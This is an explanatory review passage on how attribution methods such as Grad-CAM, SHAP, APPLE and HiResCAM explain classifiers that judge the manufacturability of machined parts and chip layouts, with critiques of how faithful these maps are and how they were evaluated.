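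The group's 3D-GradCAM extends Grad-CAM to three dimensions by averaging the gradients over the length, width and height of each feature map. Because the layer of 128 neurons comes between these feature maps and the classification, the attribution map lacks a guarantee that holds for some simpler networks. When the software draws the attribution map over the part, each point on the screen shows the sum of the map's values along the line of sight, so a hole that points towards the viewer can look hotter than the same hole seen from the side.

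### Reading the test results

The network classified 71.4% of the test parts correctly when it received only voxels and 79.4% when it also received surface normals. Accepting every part would have been correct about 60% of the time.

The published confusion table, which counts right and wrong verdicts for good and faulty parts, has two of its column headings the wrong way round. "Positive" means a good part here. For the network with normals, the table lists 334 true positives, 201 true negatives, 74 false positives and 65 false negatives. A false negative should be a good part that the network rejected, so the number of good parts should be 334 + 65 = 399. But there were 408, which is 334 + 74. The same thing happens for the network without normals, where 391 + 17 is 408 and 391 + 176 is 567. The figures fit only if the 74 are good parts that the network rejected and the 65 are faulty parts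 that it accepted. The text of the 2017 version supports this reading, because Balu and colleagues use "false negative" there for faulty parts that the network accepted. (The counts add up to 674 rather than 675, so one part is missing.)

The group also tried two other kinds of input. *Learning Localized Geometric Features Using 3D-CNN* (Balu, Ghadai and colleagues, 2016) describes the first, in which each voxel has three numbers. All three are 1 inside the metal and 0 outside it, and at the surface they hold the normal. The second, from the 2017 version, is a distance field, in which each voxel inside the metal stores its distance to the nearest surface, measured along the grid's axes. The table gives the results for all four inputs, with the headings corrected.

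| Input | Good parts accepted | Good parts rejected | Faulty parts rejected | Faulty parts accepted | Accuracy | Share of rejections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxels only | 391 | 17 | 90 | 176 | 71.4% | 16% |
| Voxels and normals | 334 | 74 | 201 | 65 | 79.4% | 27% |
| Voxels and normals merged | 405 | 3 | 131 | 135 | 79.5% | 2% |
| Distance field (2017) | 370 | 38 | 200 | 67 | 84.4% | 16% |

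Adding normals raised the number of faulty parts caught from 90 to 201 out of 266, but false rejections also rose from 17 to 74, or 27% of the network's 275 rejections. The network with the merged input had almost the same accuracy, but nearly all of its rejections were right and it accepted half of the faulty parts. The accuracy is therefore little help to a designer deciding whether to believe a rejection. The distance field caught about as many faulty parts as the separate normals with half as many false rejections, so it is a little surprising that the 2018 article uses normals.

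It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the normals. In the 2017 version, a network given only voxels reached 78.4% on a test set with equal numbers of good and faulty parts. That is seven points higher than the 2018 figure for the same kind of input, a difference nearly as large as the eight points that the normals added.

The 27% figure also depends on the share of designs that are faulty, about 40% in this test. If a design office sent the network 1,000 designs, 100 of them faulty, the network would catch 76 of the faulty designs and reject 163 of the 900 good ones at the same error rates. About two thirds of its rejections would be false.

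The results were worse on parts that looked less like the training data. In the 2016 paper, Balu and colleagues tested about 1,450 such parts, including L-shaped blocks, cylinders and blocks with two holes. The two-hole block belongs to this group because the network trained only on parts with a single hole. The network with normals classified 66% of these parts correctly and rejected 370 of the 726 good ones. The accuracy table in the 2018 article omits these parts.

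Ghadai and colleagues compare their network with a simple program that checks only the ratio of depth to diameter. With the largest training set, the network scored 93.4% and the program 81.4%. But they made this comparison on the training data, which favours the network. A program with all four rules would also score 100%, because those rules produced the labels. Ghadai and colleagues argue that checks for thin metal are hard to write by hand. That is fair for an arbitrary CAD file, because a program would first have to find each hole and measure the metal around it, but the program that generated the training parts already had these dimensions.

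### Maps of false rejections

When the classifier wrongly rejects a part, the design has no fault to highlight. A faithful map would still show which region led the network to reject the part, which could help a developer correct the network, but a designer who trusts the rejection would mistake that region for a fault.

Suppose the network wrongly rejects a block with one drillable hole. The hole is the block's only feature, so the map would probably highlight it, just as it would if the hole were undrillable. The designer might then spoil a good part by making the hole shallower or moving it further from the edge. If the map instead highlighted solid metal far from the hole, the designer might suspect that the rejection was wrong, although an unfaithful map of a correct rejection could look the same.

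The captions in the 2016 and 2017 papers give the true label and the network's classification for each map. The network was wrong in only one of these examples, where it accepted a faulty part with two holes. More than a quarter of the rejections in the main test were false, but neither paper shows what a map looks like for a false rejection.

### Eight illustrations

The evidence for the maps in the 2018 article is eight pictures, five of rejected parts and three of accepted ones. Ghadai and colleagues point to a part whose hole is too close to a side face. The map highlights the hole, and they count this as a correct identification.

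This test is easy to pass because the block has only one hole, so a map that highlighted every hole, good or bad, would also pass. A block with one good hole and one faulty hole is a better test because the map has to highlight only the faulty one. The 2016 paper also pictures eight parts, with captions that explain each verdict, but only one of them has a good hole and a faulty one. Five have a single hole, one has two sound holes, and one has two holes that are too close together, so neither hole alone is to blame.

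Two of the captions also reverse the rule. One gives a ratio below 5 as the reason for a rejection, and the other gives ratios above 5 as the reason for an acceptance. The map is computed after the network makes its decision, so the network never uses it, but the text says that the map correctly identifies the faulty hole and that the network rejects the part "as a result".

The group could easily have scored the maps, because their program had the position of each hole and the rules it broke. Over several hundred rejected parts with two holes, they could have counted how often the brightest point lay in the faulty one. To test whether the maps were faithful, they could have filled in the highlighted hole and run the network again. They did neither, and they didn't test whether the maps helped designers correct a part, so their conclusion that the feedback is helpful is based on the pictures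 alone.

### How finely the map can point

Two pooling steps reduce the grid from 64 voxels along each side to 16 cells, so each cell of the map is about 0.3 inch wide. Enlarging the map makes it look smooth but adds no detail. The narrowest holes are a third as wide as a cell. The wall beside a half-inch hole must be at least a quarter of an inch thick, which is also less than one cell. So when a hole is too close to an edge, the map can't show whether the network responded to the hole or to the thin wall.

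This estimate uses the network in the 2018 article. The 2016 paper and a workshop paper by Ghadai, Balu and colleagues (2017), *Learning and Visualizing Localized Geometric Features Using 3D-CNN*, report the same test counts but show the second pooling step after the last convolutional layer. In that arrangement, the cells would be about 0.16 inch wide, still wider than the smallest holes.

A bright cell also depends on much more of the part than the cell itself covers. With the filter sizes in the 2018 article, each cell in the last convolutional layer depends on a region 21 voxels across, or about 1.6 inches. Hole B is 3 inches deep, so no single cell has information about its full depth. To compare the hole's depth with its diameter, the network has to combine several cells in the layer of 128 neurons, after the layer that the map displays. The map could therefore show roughly where hole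 B is, but it can't show the comparison used to judge the hole faulty, because that happens in a layer with no positions to highlight.

### Checking a large part piece by piece

Real parts are often larger than five inches and have many holes. To check one, Ghadai and colleagues cut out a window of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels, run the network on it, move the window by one voxel and repeat. They record each verdict at the centre of its window. The result looks like an attribution map, but it shows the network's verdicts and uses no gradients. Their first large part has about 4.7 million voxels, so it needs roughly that many runs of the network.

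The map has square patches of false alarms around the holes because the network tends to reject windows that contain only part of a hole. A window that cuts through the side of a hole contains a hole with no wall on that side, which would break the rules if the window were the whole part. Only the result at the middle of each patch, where the window contains the entire hole, is meant to count.

Ghadai and colleagues report that these central verdicts were right for all the good and faulty holes on the first part and on a second part, which resembles a mould with cooling holes. This is better evidence than the eight pictures because it compares the verdict on each hole with a known answer, but it covers only two parts. The first part also had two holes that were acceptable individually but too close together, which the researchers don't mention in their written comparison.

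A designer would have to know to ignore most of the red on this map and know where each hole's centre is. But if the software has the hole centres, it can place one window on each hole and skip the other few million windows.

### Later work on mechanical parts

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Manufacturing Cost Estimation and Machining Feature Visualization*, Yoo and Kang (2020) applied 3D Grad-CAM to a network that predicts the cost of machined parts. Their maps highlight the features that raise the predicted cost, and they suggest that online workshops could use the maps to propose cheaper designs. They present the maps as proof that the network detects machining features and distinguishes features of the same kind by how hard they are to machine. This argument assumes that the maps are faithful, and a designer would want to know whether they are.

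Schönhof and colleagues compared the squared gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and LIME on a single sheet-metal part. They had too few labelled parts to train a large network from scratch, so they first trained most of the network to reconstruct 10,000 unlabelled CAD models. They then computed maps for the verdicts on gripping, orienting and separating the part. They did not score the twelve resulting maps. Scoring them would have been harder than in the drilling study, because the experts had rated whole parts and nobody had marked which region made a part hard to grip. The comparison between methods is also only approximate, because they applied LIME to a point cloud and the gradient to voxels.

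Deylami and colleagues attribute a classifier's decisions to named dimensions, which a designer can edit directly. They computed SHAP values for one that correctly labelled 97% of the faulty drilled-block designs and 98% of the good ones. These results are far better than the Iowa State group's, but that group tested on holes wider than any in training, while Deylami's group drew its training and test designs from the same ranges. Over many designs, the SHAP values agreed with the drilling rules, with deeper holes counting against a design and wider holes in its favour.

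They also checked the attributions on the block with planted mistakes by changing dimensions and running the classifier again. The first two steps show that the same dimension can be highlighted for different faults. The original pocket had sharp inner corners, and the corner radius had the largest negative attribution. Rounding the corners to 2.5 mm raised the probability of being makeable only from 0.004 to 0.022, and the corner radius still had the largest negative attribution. A cutter thin enough to fit the rounded corners couldn't reach the bottom of the pocket. A radius of 5 mm solved that problem. The attributions highlighted the right dimension both times, but someone who knew about milling had to work out what was wrong with it.

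A feature graph would let software assign attributions to whole features such as ribs and pockets. Indupally, Alawadhi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging CAD and Data-Driven Design*, represent the inner frame of a car hood as such a graph, linking each feature to the one that supports it. Their network predicts the frame's stress, mass and deflection rather than accepting or rejecting the design. They suggest using SHAP or a similar method to find the rib that most affects the predicted stress, so that an engineer could change its thickness and get a new prediction within seconds. They haven't tested this, and they warn that such an attribution would explain the model but wouldn't establish a physical cause.

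Mounmo, Chien and Mitrovic (2026), in *Shape*, produce a heatmap without a verdict to explain. They trained a network on about 58,000 CAD models by hiding half of each model's local geometry and having the network predict it from the rest. The heatmap shows where the prediction is furthest from the actual shape. They say it highlights unusual fillets, sharp edges and surface defects, but they tested the network's predictions and its ability to match similar shapes, not the heatmap. Unusual geometry can be easy to make, and a common mistake may not look unusual. If many of the training models had holes that were too deep, hole B might not show up on the heatmap.

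General-purpose AI models can also colour the features of a part directly. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) tests this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and counts the false detections. On one housing, the model listed the overall hollow shape as a machining feature, which counted as an error because that shape is the basic form of the part. The colours are the model's answer to a question about the part, so an engineer can check them against the part. They aren't attributions, so a correctly coloured hole is no evidence that the hole influenced a rejection.

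## Chip layout classifiers checked against simulated defects

The Iowa State group knew the location of every badly placed or overly deep hole but never scored its attribution maps against those locations. Researchers in chip design have scored maps this way, because a lithography simulator can calculate where a layout will print badly.

### How a simulator locates a defect

A chip factory prints wires by shining light through a mask, a plate that carries the layout's pattern, onto a light-sensitive coating called resist. The wires are narrower than the light's wavelength, so the printed shapes are blurred. Blurring can join two neighbouring wires, causing a short circuit, or break a wire, causing an open circuit. The surrounding metal also affects how a wire prints, up to a distance that Sun and colleagues take to be roughly 400 nanometres.

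The simulator models the light and the resist and draws the outlines of the metal that would result. Where the outlines show a short or a break, it places an error marker. Software cuts the layout into square clips and labels a clip a hotspot if an error marker overlaps a smaller square in its centre. Defects near the clip's edge don't count, because some of the metal that affects them lies outside the clip.

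An error marker shows where the defect is, but the metal that causes it is mostly around the marker. Sun and colleagues therefore extended each marker by 150 nanometres on every side before comparing it with an attribution map. A marker typically covers about 2.5% of a clip. If the marker is square, extending it increases it to about seven times its original area, or 18% of the clip, which makes the comparison fairly lenient.

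The group simulated its clips with a freely available description of a 45-nanometre manufacturing process and trained on about 448,000 of them. It could not use the public clip collections that other researchers use, because they lack error markers and the process details needed to simulate them are proprietary.

### Where the maps of three earlier detectors fell

Sun and colleagues trained three published hotspot detectors on their own clips. They computed maps with LIME, Grad-CAM and three variants of Grad-CAM, which differ mainly in how they weight the feature maps.

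The oldest detector, from 2019, converts each clip into frequency components before classifying it. Its maps from Grad-CAM and its variants tended to highlight the corners or borders of the clip, where there was no error marker. The maps for a 2021 detector, whose weights can take only two values, sometimes highlighted the edges of long wires unrelated to the defect. The third detector, from 2022, has attention layers, which learn to give some parts of the image more weight than others. For this detector, the Score-CAM variant highlighted an area close to the defect, but the other variants again highlighted corners and borders.

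All three detectors were accurate, so Sun and colleagues concluded that the detectors based correct verdicts on irrelevant parts of the layout. This would be a serious fault, because metal in the corner of a clip can't cause a defect in the middle. The corner is about 785 nanometres from the centre, nearly twice the distance over which metal normally affects printing.

But the LIME maps don't fit this conclusion. For all the detectors, LIME highlighted small regions near the defect, though not exactly on it. With the same weights and clips, the 2019 detector thus appears to rely on the corners of the clip under one method and on metal near the defect under LIME.

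### When a map misses the defect, is the map wrong or the model?

Suppose the map highlights a wire in the corner, but the simulator has marked a narrow gap in the middle. The detector may have learned a shortcut, such as a wire pattern that happened to be common around hotspots in the training data, or the map may have highlighted the wrong place. To help tell which, an engineer could delete the corner wire and run the detector again, then put the wire back, widen the gap until the simulator finds no defect, and run the detector once more.

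| Score after deleting the corner wire | Score after widening the gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays high | The map is right and the detector relies on the wrong metal |
| Stays high | Falls | The detector relies on the right metal and the map is wrong |
| Falls | Falls | The detector relies on both and the map shows only part of the cause |
| Stays high | Stays high | Each is enough alone, or the cause is elsewhere |

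Deleting a wire can also leave a clip unlike any in the training data, so even a clear result needs some caution. Sun and colleagues don't report edits of this kind. The nearest they come is a test in which they multiply each clip by its map, so that unhighlighted metal fades, and run the detector on the faded clip. If $y$ is the detector's original score for a hotspot and $o$ is its score for the faded clip, the drop is

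$$\frac{\max(0,\; y - o)}{y}$$

If a score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the drop is one third. The average drop with Grad-CAM and its variants was larger for the three earlier detectors than for the group's own detector.

A large drop in the score when the unhighlighted metal fades seems to be evidence against the map, because it suggests that the detector was using metal the map had left out. Sun and colleagues instead take a large drop as a sign that the detector has missed crucial information. The drops are not conclusive evidence against the maps, because a clip with large areas of half-strength metal is a strange input, and a detector might give it a low score for that reason alone.

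*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds to the suspicion about the maps. It covers networks that classify defects on wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. One network has the same type of attention layer as the hotspot detector from 2022. For a wafer with a defect in the centre, this network's Grad-CAM map was almost uniformly dark. More often, the highlight stayed in one quadrant of the image. The audit traced the dark maps to the gradients in the relevant layers and ruled out a programming error. A highlight in the corner can therefore come from Grad-CAM itself. However, wafer images are very different from layouts, and the hotspot detectors may not have had this problem.

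### Training a detector on the error markers

Sun and colleagues addressed this by giving the detector the location of the defect during training. The first part of their network takes a clip and predicts a defect map, which gives every pixel a probability of belonging to an error marker, the stretched area around one, or the background. The second part classifies the clip from this map. Training penalises errors in both the map and the classification, and the correct map for a defect-free clip is empty. Once trained, the network needs only the layout as input.

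They also tested the parts separately. Adding attention layers to a plain detector increased the share of hotspots it caught, but its Grad-CAM maps still missed the defects. Adding the error markers improved both the detection rate and the maps. Stretching the markers was essential, because a network trained on the original small ones produced noisy defect maps and was less accurate.

The full detector caught 99.78% of hotspots and rejected 5.29% of clips without hotspots, better on both measures than the three earlier detectors. It takes 4.69 milliseconds per clip, compared with almost 3.8 seconds for the simulator.

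The validation set has 888 hotspots and 15,405 sound clips, so rejecting even 5.29% of the sound clips produces many false rejections. At these rates, the detector catches 886 hotspots and rejects 815 sound clips, which makes 48% of its rejections false. The overlap scores cover only the real hotspots, because a sound clip has no error marker to compare with. The study therefore provides no evidence about where the map points for nearly half of the rejections a designer would receive.

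For real hotspots, the new detector's Grad-CAM maps overlapped the stretched markers better than any earlier detector's maps did. Some of this agreement is built into the network, because the layers that classify the clip receive only the predicted defect map. The last convolutional layer has one filter for hotspots and one for sound clips, and the network pools each filter's output into a score. If it pools by averaging, the hotspot score is the average of one feature map, and Grad-CAM displays that feature map. Sun and colleagues also trained this layer to produce strong peaks, partly to stabilise the maps. They describe this step only for their own detector.

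Another weakness of the test is that every counted error marker overlaps the centre of its clip, so a map that always highlighted the centre would score quite well without depending on the detector. Comparing the detector's maps with such a map would show how much of their overlap with the markers is due to the detector.

In one published example, the detector wrongly accepted a hotspot, but the Grad-CAM map still highlighted the defect. Sun and colleagues suggest that a designer could run the simulator when the map contradicts the classification in this way. The suggestion is plausible, but its value depends on how many defect-free clips have similar highlights. The detector correctly accepted about 14,590 defect-free clips and missed two hotspots. If 1% of those clips had a convincing highlight, the designer would simulate about 146 of them to find two hotspots.

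A designer who uses this detector may not need an attribution map, because the predicted defect map already shows where the fault should be. Other detectors also predict the location directly, much as object-detection software draws boxes around cars. *LithoHoD* (2024) criticises these for learning to recognise only the bad patterns in their training data, and adds a lithography simulator to the detector to help it generalise. A predicted location can be wrong, but an engineer can check it against the simulator without having to establish whether it shows what the network relied on.

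### APPLE and the shapes in a layout

Retraining isn't an option for a company that has bought a detector or wants to keep the one it has. *APPLE* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explainer that works on any finished detector. It tests whole metal shapes and looks for a small group of them that accounts for the detector's verdict.

Let $X$ be the clip, $x$ a group of shapes from it, and $X - x$ the clip without them. The detector's raw score $F$ is positive for a hotspot and negative for a sound clip. APPLE chooses the group

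$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{|F(x) - F(X - x)|}{A(x)}$$

For a rejected clip, the group should score high on its own, and the rest of the clip should score low. The penalty $A(x)$ is the square of the number of shapes in the group. Without it, the software could choose the entire clip, which would not explain the rejection.

Suppose a clip has six wires and a raw score of 4, and the fault is that wires 3 and 4 are too close together. The table gives invented scores for four of the possible groups.

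| Group | Score alone | Score of the rest | Difference | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire 1 | −2 | 4 | −6 | 1 | −6 |
| Wire 3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wires 3 and 4 | 3 | −3 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Wires 2, 3 and 4 | 3.5 | −3.2 | 6.7 | 9 | 0.74 |

The pair of wires 3 and 4 scores highest. Wire 3 scores low alone because a single wire has nothing to short against, and adding wire 2 to the pair gains too little to offset the larger penalty.

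The table uses the signed difference. With the absolute value in the published formula, the harmless wire 1 would get the highest score, 6. The formula is meant to cover both verdicts, with positive differences for rejections and negative ones for acceptances, but the absolute value removes the sign that distinguishes them. The version in Zhang and colleagues' conference slides has no absolute value and gives the right answer for a rejection.

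The penalty also favours single shapes. A pair is chosen only if its difference is more than four times that of the best single wire. If wire 3 alone had scored −1, its result would have been 2, and the designer would have seen only one side of the gap. As with an empty baseline, the map can never highlight the gap itself.

After choosing the shapes, the software cuts each one into four equal parts along its longer side and repeats the search on these parts. It considers only groups of up to three neighbouring shapes, because most hotspots have a local cause. Zhang and colleagues checked that no group of four would have won, which is unsurprising given the penalty of 16. Each clip has fewer than 20 shapes, so the search takes about half a second, compared with 18 seconds for LIME with 300 samples.

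### Overlap and accuracy across four detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested APPLE on a public 2012 benchmark in which every hotspot lies at the centre of its clip. Neither the detector nor the explainer received this information. The first detector caught 98% of hotspots while rejecting fewer than 5% of sound clips. In the published examples, APPLE's regions cover the centre well, while LIME's regions are scattered over the clip.

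They then trained less accurate detectors and measured how much of each true hotspot the explanations covered. To make the comparison fair, they used only clips that all four detectors had rejected. For APPLE, coverage rose with accuracy (correlation 0.96). For LIME, coverage stayed low and roughly flat; according to the slides, it fell slightly as accuracy rose.

The correlation of 0.96 is based on only four detectors, so it barely passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance, which requires a correlation above 0.95 for a sample that small. It also compares whole detectors rather than individual verdicts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user could judge a verdict by inspecting its explanation, but they don't report whether the explanations for wrong rejections looked different from those for correct ones.

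To address the objection that the hotspots were all in the centre, they joined clips into ones with four times the area and up to four hotspots in different positions. APPLE's regions still covered the hotspots in the examples they show. When a clip has several hotspots, the software removes the first region it finds, runs the detector again and repeats this until the detector accepts what is left. This avoids the blank map that plain occlusion can give for a design with two faults.

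APPLE chooses a region based on how the detector's output changes when shapes are removed, and for most rejected clips, removing the region reversed the verdict. The region is therefore a cause of the detector's verdict, at least for this kind of change. When the region misses the hotspot, the error is more likely in the detector than in APPLE's explanation, which fits the lower coverage of the less accurate detectors. Removing shapes can still produce clips unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues plotted the altered clips and found that they overlapped with real ones, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule out odd behaviour on individual clips.

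Zhang and colleagues applied APPLE to a detector with the same frequency conversion as the 2019 detector, and the explanations covered 64% of the metal in the hotspot regions. Sun and colleagues had blamed this conversion for the 2019 detector's poor maps, because it discards part of the spatial arrangement. APPLE's result suggests that a detector with this conversion can still respond to the right metal, and that Grad-CAM put the corner highlights in the wrong place. However, the two groups trained on different clips, so their detectors may have behaved differently. Running both methods on one detector would show whether the poor maps came from the detector or from Grad-CAM.

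Zhang and colleagues admit that there is no standard answer to which explanation of a verdict is correct. They prefer APPLE partly because its explanations highlight the actual hotspot, which an accurate detector ought to rely on. But they also want people to use the explanations to check whether a detector is trustworthy. If a detector had reached high accuracy through a shortcut, the same reasoning would lead them to prefer an explainer that didn't show the shortcut.

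### A cause that the researchers planted

A test with a poisoned detector avoids this circularity. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small extra shape, called a trigger, to some of the hotspot-free layout clips in the training data. The detector learns to accept any clip that contains the trigger, even if the clip has a real hotspot. Researchers therefore know, without consulting a map, why the detector accepts such a clip.

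APPLE's regions coincided with the trigger in the hotspots that the detector wrongly accepted. On average, the trigger alone scored lower than an empty clip. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than overlap with a hotspot, because the trigger caused the detector's decision and has nothing to do with the design fault. But the evidence is limited to pictures and average scores, with no count of how often APPLE found the trigger. The trigger was also a separate metal shape, which is what APPLE searches for, so a detector that relied on overall wiring density would be a harder case.

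Removing the trigger did not fully restore the correct verdict either. The remaining layout scored close to zero on average, on the border between acceptance and rejection.

When APPLE removed the most influential region from a clip that the detector had rightly accepted, the score barely changed. For a rejected clip, by contrast, the chosen region alone scored about as high as the whole clip, and the rest of the clip scored below zero. This makes sense because a single defect is enough to fail a clip, so a sound clip must be free of defects everywhere. A highlighted region can therefore explain a rejection, but one region is unlikely to explain why a clip passed.

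An explanation that covers the hotspot is also of limited use if it covers too much else. Suppose an explainer flags 95% of the faulty pieces in a layout but also 30% of the harmless ones. In a clip with 20 pieces, two of them faulty, a designer would usually see both faulty pieces flagged along with about five harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much harmless area the explanations covered, and on their most accurate detector APPLE covered less of it than LIME did.

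### Design-rule violations and named features

A layout can also fail before anyone simulates the printing. After software places a chip's components, it connects them with wires in several metal layers, joined by vertical links called vias. Global routing first plans the connections on a coarse grid. Detailed routing then draws every wire, which can take hours or days, and a checker looks for broken design rules, such as wires that are too close together. A design-rule hotspot is a grid cell that will contain at least one violation. If a classifier could predict these cells from the global plan, designers could move components before detailed routing.

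Zeng, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2020) were the first to use SHAP to explain individual predictions of design rule check (DRC) hotspots, in *Explainable DRC Hotspot Prediction with Random Forest and SHAP Tree Explainer*. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Zeng (2021) describes the work in detail in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Better Design of Very Large Scale Integrated Circuits*.

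For each grid cell, the forest receives 387 named numerical features describing the cell and its eight neighbours. Of these, 99 describe positions, pins, components and blocked areas. The other 288 describe congestion by giving the number of wires or vias that fit in a place, the number planned there, and the difference. The difference can be calculated from the other two numbers, so SHAP can divide the credit for one overcrowded place among several features.

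In one example, the forest's output was 0.56, compared with an average of 0.016. The largest contribution, about 0.05, came from a border between cells in the fifth metal layer, where the plan had four more wires than would fit. Six other borders were also too full. This explanation is more useful to a designer than a bright patch because it identifies the layer and the kind of congestion.

Zeng compared the explanations of three correctly predicted hotspots with the violations that appeared after detailed routing. The metal layers are numbered M1 to M5 from the bottom up, and each via layer (V1 to V4) connects the metal layer of the same number to the one above.

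| Hotspot | Main contributions according to SHAP | Violations found later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too many wires at several borders, mostly in M5, and many vias in V2 | 60, in M2 to M5 and V2 to V4 |
| 2 | Many vias in V2 and V3 | 2 in M2, 5 in M3 and 3 in M4 |
| 3 | Too many wires in M3 and M4 | 1 in M3 and 1 in M4 |

Zeng considers all three explanations consistent with the outcomes. Consistency is easy to achieve for hotspot 1, because almost any sign of congestion would match 60 violations in seven layers. For hotspot 2, the crowded vias lie directly below and above M3, where half of the violations were. Hotspot 3 is the most convincing, because M5 also had a border with too many wires that looked just as bad on the congestion map, but SHAP gave it little weight, and M5 had no violations.

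Three cases are still very few out of the 2,616 hotspots in the 14 test designs. Explaining one hotspot takes 1.4 seconds, so explaining all of them would have taken about an hour. Zeng could then have counted how often the layers with the highest attributions were the ones with violations.

All three cases were also correct predictions. At the threshold Zeng chose, the forest rejects 0.5% of sound cells and catches 50.6% of hotspots, and 52.0% of its rejections are right, averaged over the 12 designs that had any violations. The share of correct rejections was 94% on one design and 3% on another, which had only two real hotspots among 6,491 cells. The explanation for a false rejection would probably also list crowded borders and vias. The crowding would be real, but the router would have found a way through it, and the designer couldn't tell that from the explanation.

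### Scoring attributions on planted defects

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Layout Pattern Analysis with Deep Causal Estimation*, scored attributions on hundreds of cases by planting the defects themselves. They worked on finished chips that fail a test. The diagnosis report for a failing chip lists several possible causes, and engineers want to know which layout pattern is behind a whole series of failures. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to relate layout patterns to defects, then used an attribution method to estimate how much the probability of a defect changes when a pattern is present instead of absent:

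$$\big|E[y \mid do(x_i = 1)] - E[y \mid do(x_i = 0)]\big|$$

Here $y$ is the network's output for the defect and $x_i$ indicates whether pattern $i$ is present. $do$ means the value is set from outside, as in an experiment, rather than observed.

An attribution map explains one verdict, but attribution can also be used to look for the cause of a design fault by pooling evidence from many failing chips. It finds the real cause only if the network has learned the right relationship, which can be checked by planting defects. Chen and colleagues created 268 sets of reports from three chip layouts, each set with a single planted cause. The pattern with the highest attribution was the true cause in about 99% of the sets, averaged over the layouts, compared with 97% for a commercial tool and 46% for a simple count of how often each pattern appeared in the reports relative to the layout. When each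 set had three planted causes, and most sets also had some unrelated failures, average accuracy was 81% on one layout and 68% on another.

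## What the mathematics guarantees about an attribution

For some classifiers, there is a standard answer to which explanation of a verdict is correct, although Zhang's group wrote that there is none. If the rejection score is a sum with a separate term for each part of the design, each part's share of the score is its term. Most neural networks don't compute such a sum, and several groups have proved limits on what an attribution can reveal about them.

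### Scores that are sums

A score is additive if it has the form

$$S(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

where each function $f_i$ depends on only one part of the design. Replacing part $i$ with its baseline value $x'_i$ then changes the score by $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$, whatever the other parts look like. Occlusion measures exactly this change. Shapley values give the same number because the part adds the same amount in every order, and so do integrated gradients, because the slope of $f_i$ adds up to this difference along the path. The uncapped score of the two-hole block is additive, so all three methods gave hole B an attribution of 1.

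Linear scores are the simplest case. If software fills in missing features with values from other designs, a feature's SHAP value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\mu_i$ is its average (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026).

The classifier that rejects any block with more than 4.5 inches of total hole depth is linear. Its score for the two-hole block is 2.0 + 3.0 − 4.5 = 0.5. With a solid block as the baseline, the attributions are 2.0 for hole A and 3.0 for hole B. If the average hole in the training data is 2.0 inches deep, the SHAP values are 0 for hole A and 1.0 for hole B. The plain gradient is 1 per inch for both holes.

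All three answers are correct, but a designer could easily misread the second. Hole A gets 0 because it is exactly as deep as the average hole, but filling it in would still reverse the verdict. None of the three shows that hole B's fault is its ratio of depth to diameter, because this classifier doesn't use the ratio. According to Haufe and colleagues, the common methods give nonzero attributions to suppressor variables even when the model is linear. These are features that help a model only by cancelling noise in another feature, as age does in the blood-pressure example.

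### Networks with one linear step after the last feature map

A convolutional network is not additive in its voxels or pixels, but its last step can be additive in the cells of its last feature maps. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) used this to prove a guarantee. It applies to networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds the score through a single fully connected layer, meaning a weighted sum of every cell in every feature map:

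$$S = b + \sum_{k}\sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient of the score with respect to a cell is that cell's weight $w^k_{ij}$. HiResCAM multiplies each gradient by the activation in the same cell and adds the results over the feature maps:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_k w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

Each value in the map is the sum of the terms that its position contributes to the score. The values therefore total $S - b$, and a position has a positive value only if it raised the score. The proof holds only for the raw score, before any function turns it into a probability, and only for a map taken from the last convolutional layer.

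Grad-CAM averages the weights within each feature map before multiplying, and this can reverse the result. Suppose there is one feature map with two locations.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 2 |
| Weight | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score | 3 | −2 |
| HiResCAM | 3 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 2 |

With no bias, the score is 3 − 2 = 1. The average weight is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the Grad-CAM map equals the activations. It marks place 2 most strongly, although place 2 lowered the score. If the score is for rejection, the brightest spot on the designer's map is the part that counted in the design's favour. Setting its activation to 0 would raise the rejection score from 1 to 3.

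Grad-CAM's averaging of the weights does no harm if all the weights within a feature map are equal, as they are in networks that average each feature map to a single number before the last layer. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map for these networks, apart from a constant factor that disappears when the software rescales the colours. Many standard image networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, have this design, so Grad-CAM at their last convolutional layer has the same guarantee as HiResCAM. To compare the two methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin had to use variants of a ResNet and a DenseNet that don't average the feature maps.

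On those variants, they measured the distance between each map and the locations the network used. It was zero for HiResCAM and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the kind of object. The zeros follow from the proof, because the reference was the sum that HiResCAM displays, but the Grad-CAM figures show that the averaging problem occurs in trained networks as well as in contrived examples. In chest scans, Grad-CAM also made it look as if a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

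Grad-CAM nevertheless overlapped the outlines of the objects slightly better, by 31.8% to 29.1% on the ResNet variant and 29.4% to 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. Draelos and Carin suspect that it spreads the highlight beyond the places the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. People who compared 250 pairs of maps judged the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and more focused on the object for most kinds of object. Because a less faithful map can overlap an object better, there is reason for caution about the hotspot studies, which scored maps by how well they overlapped the defect.

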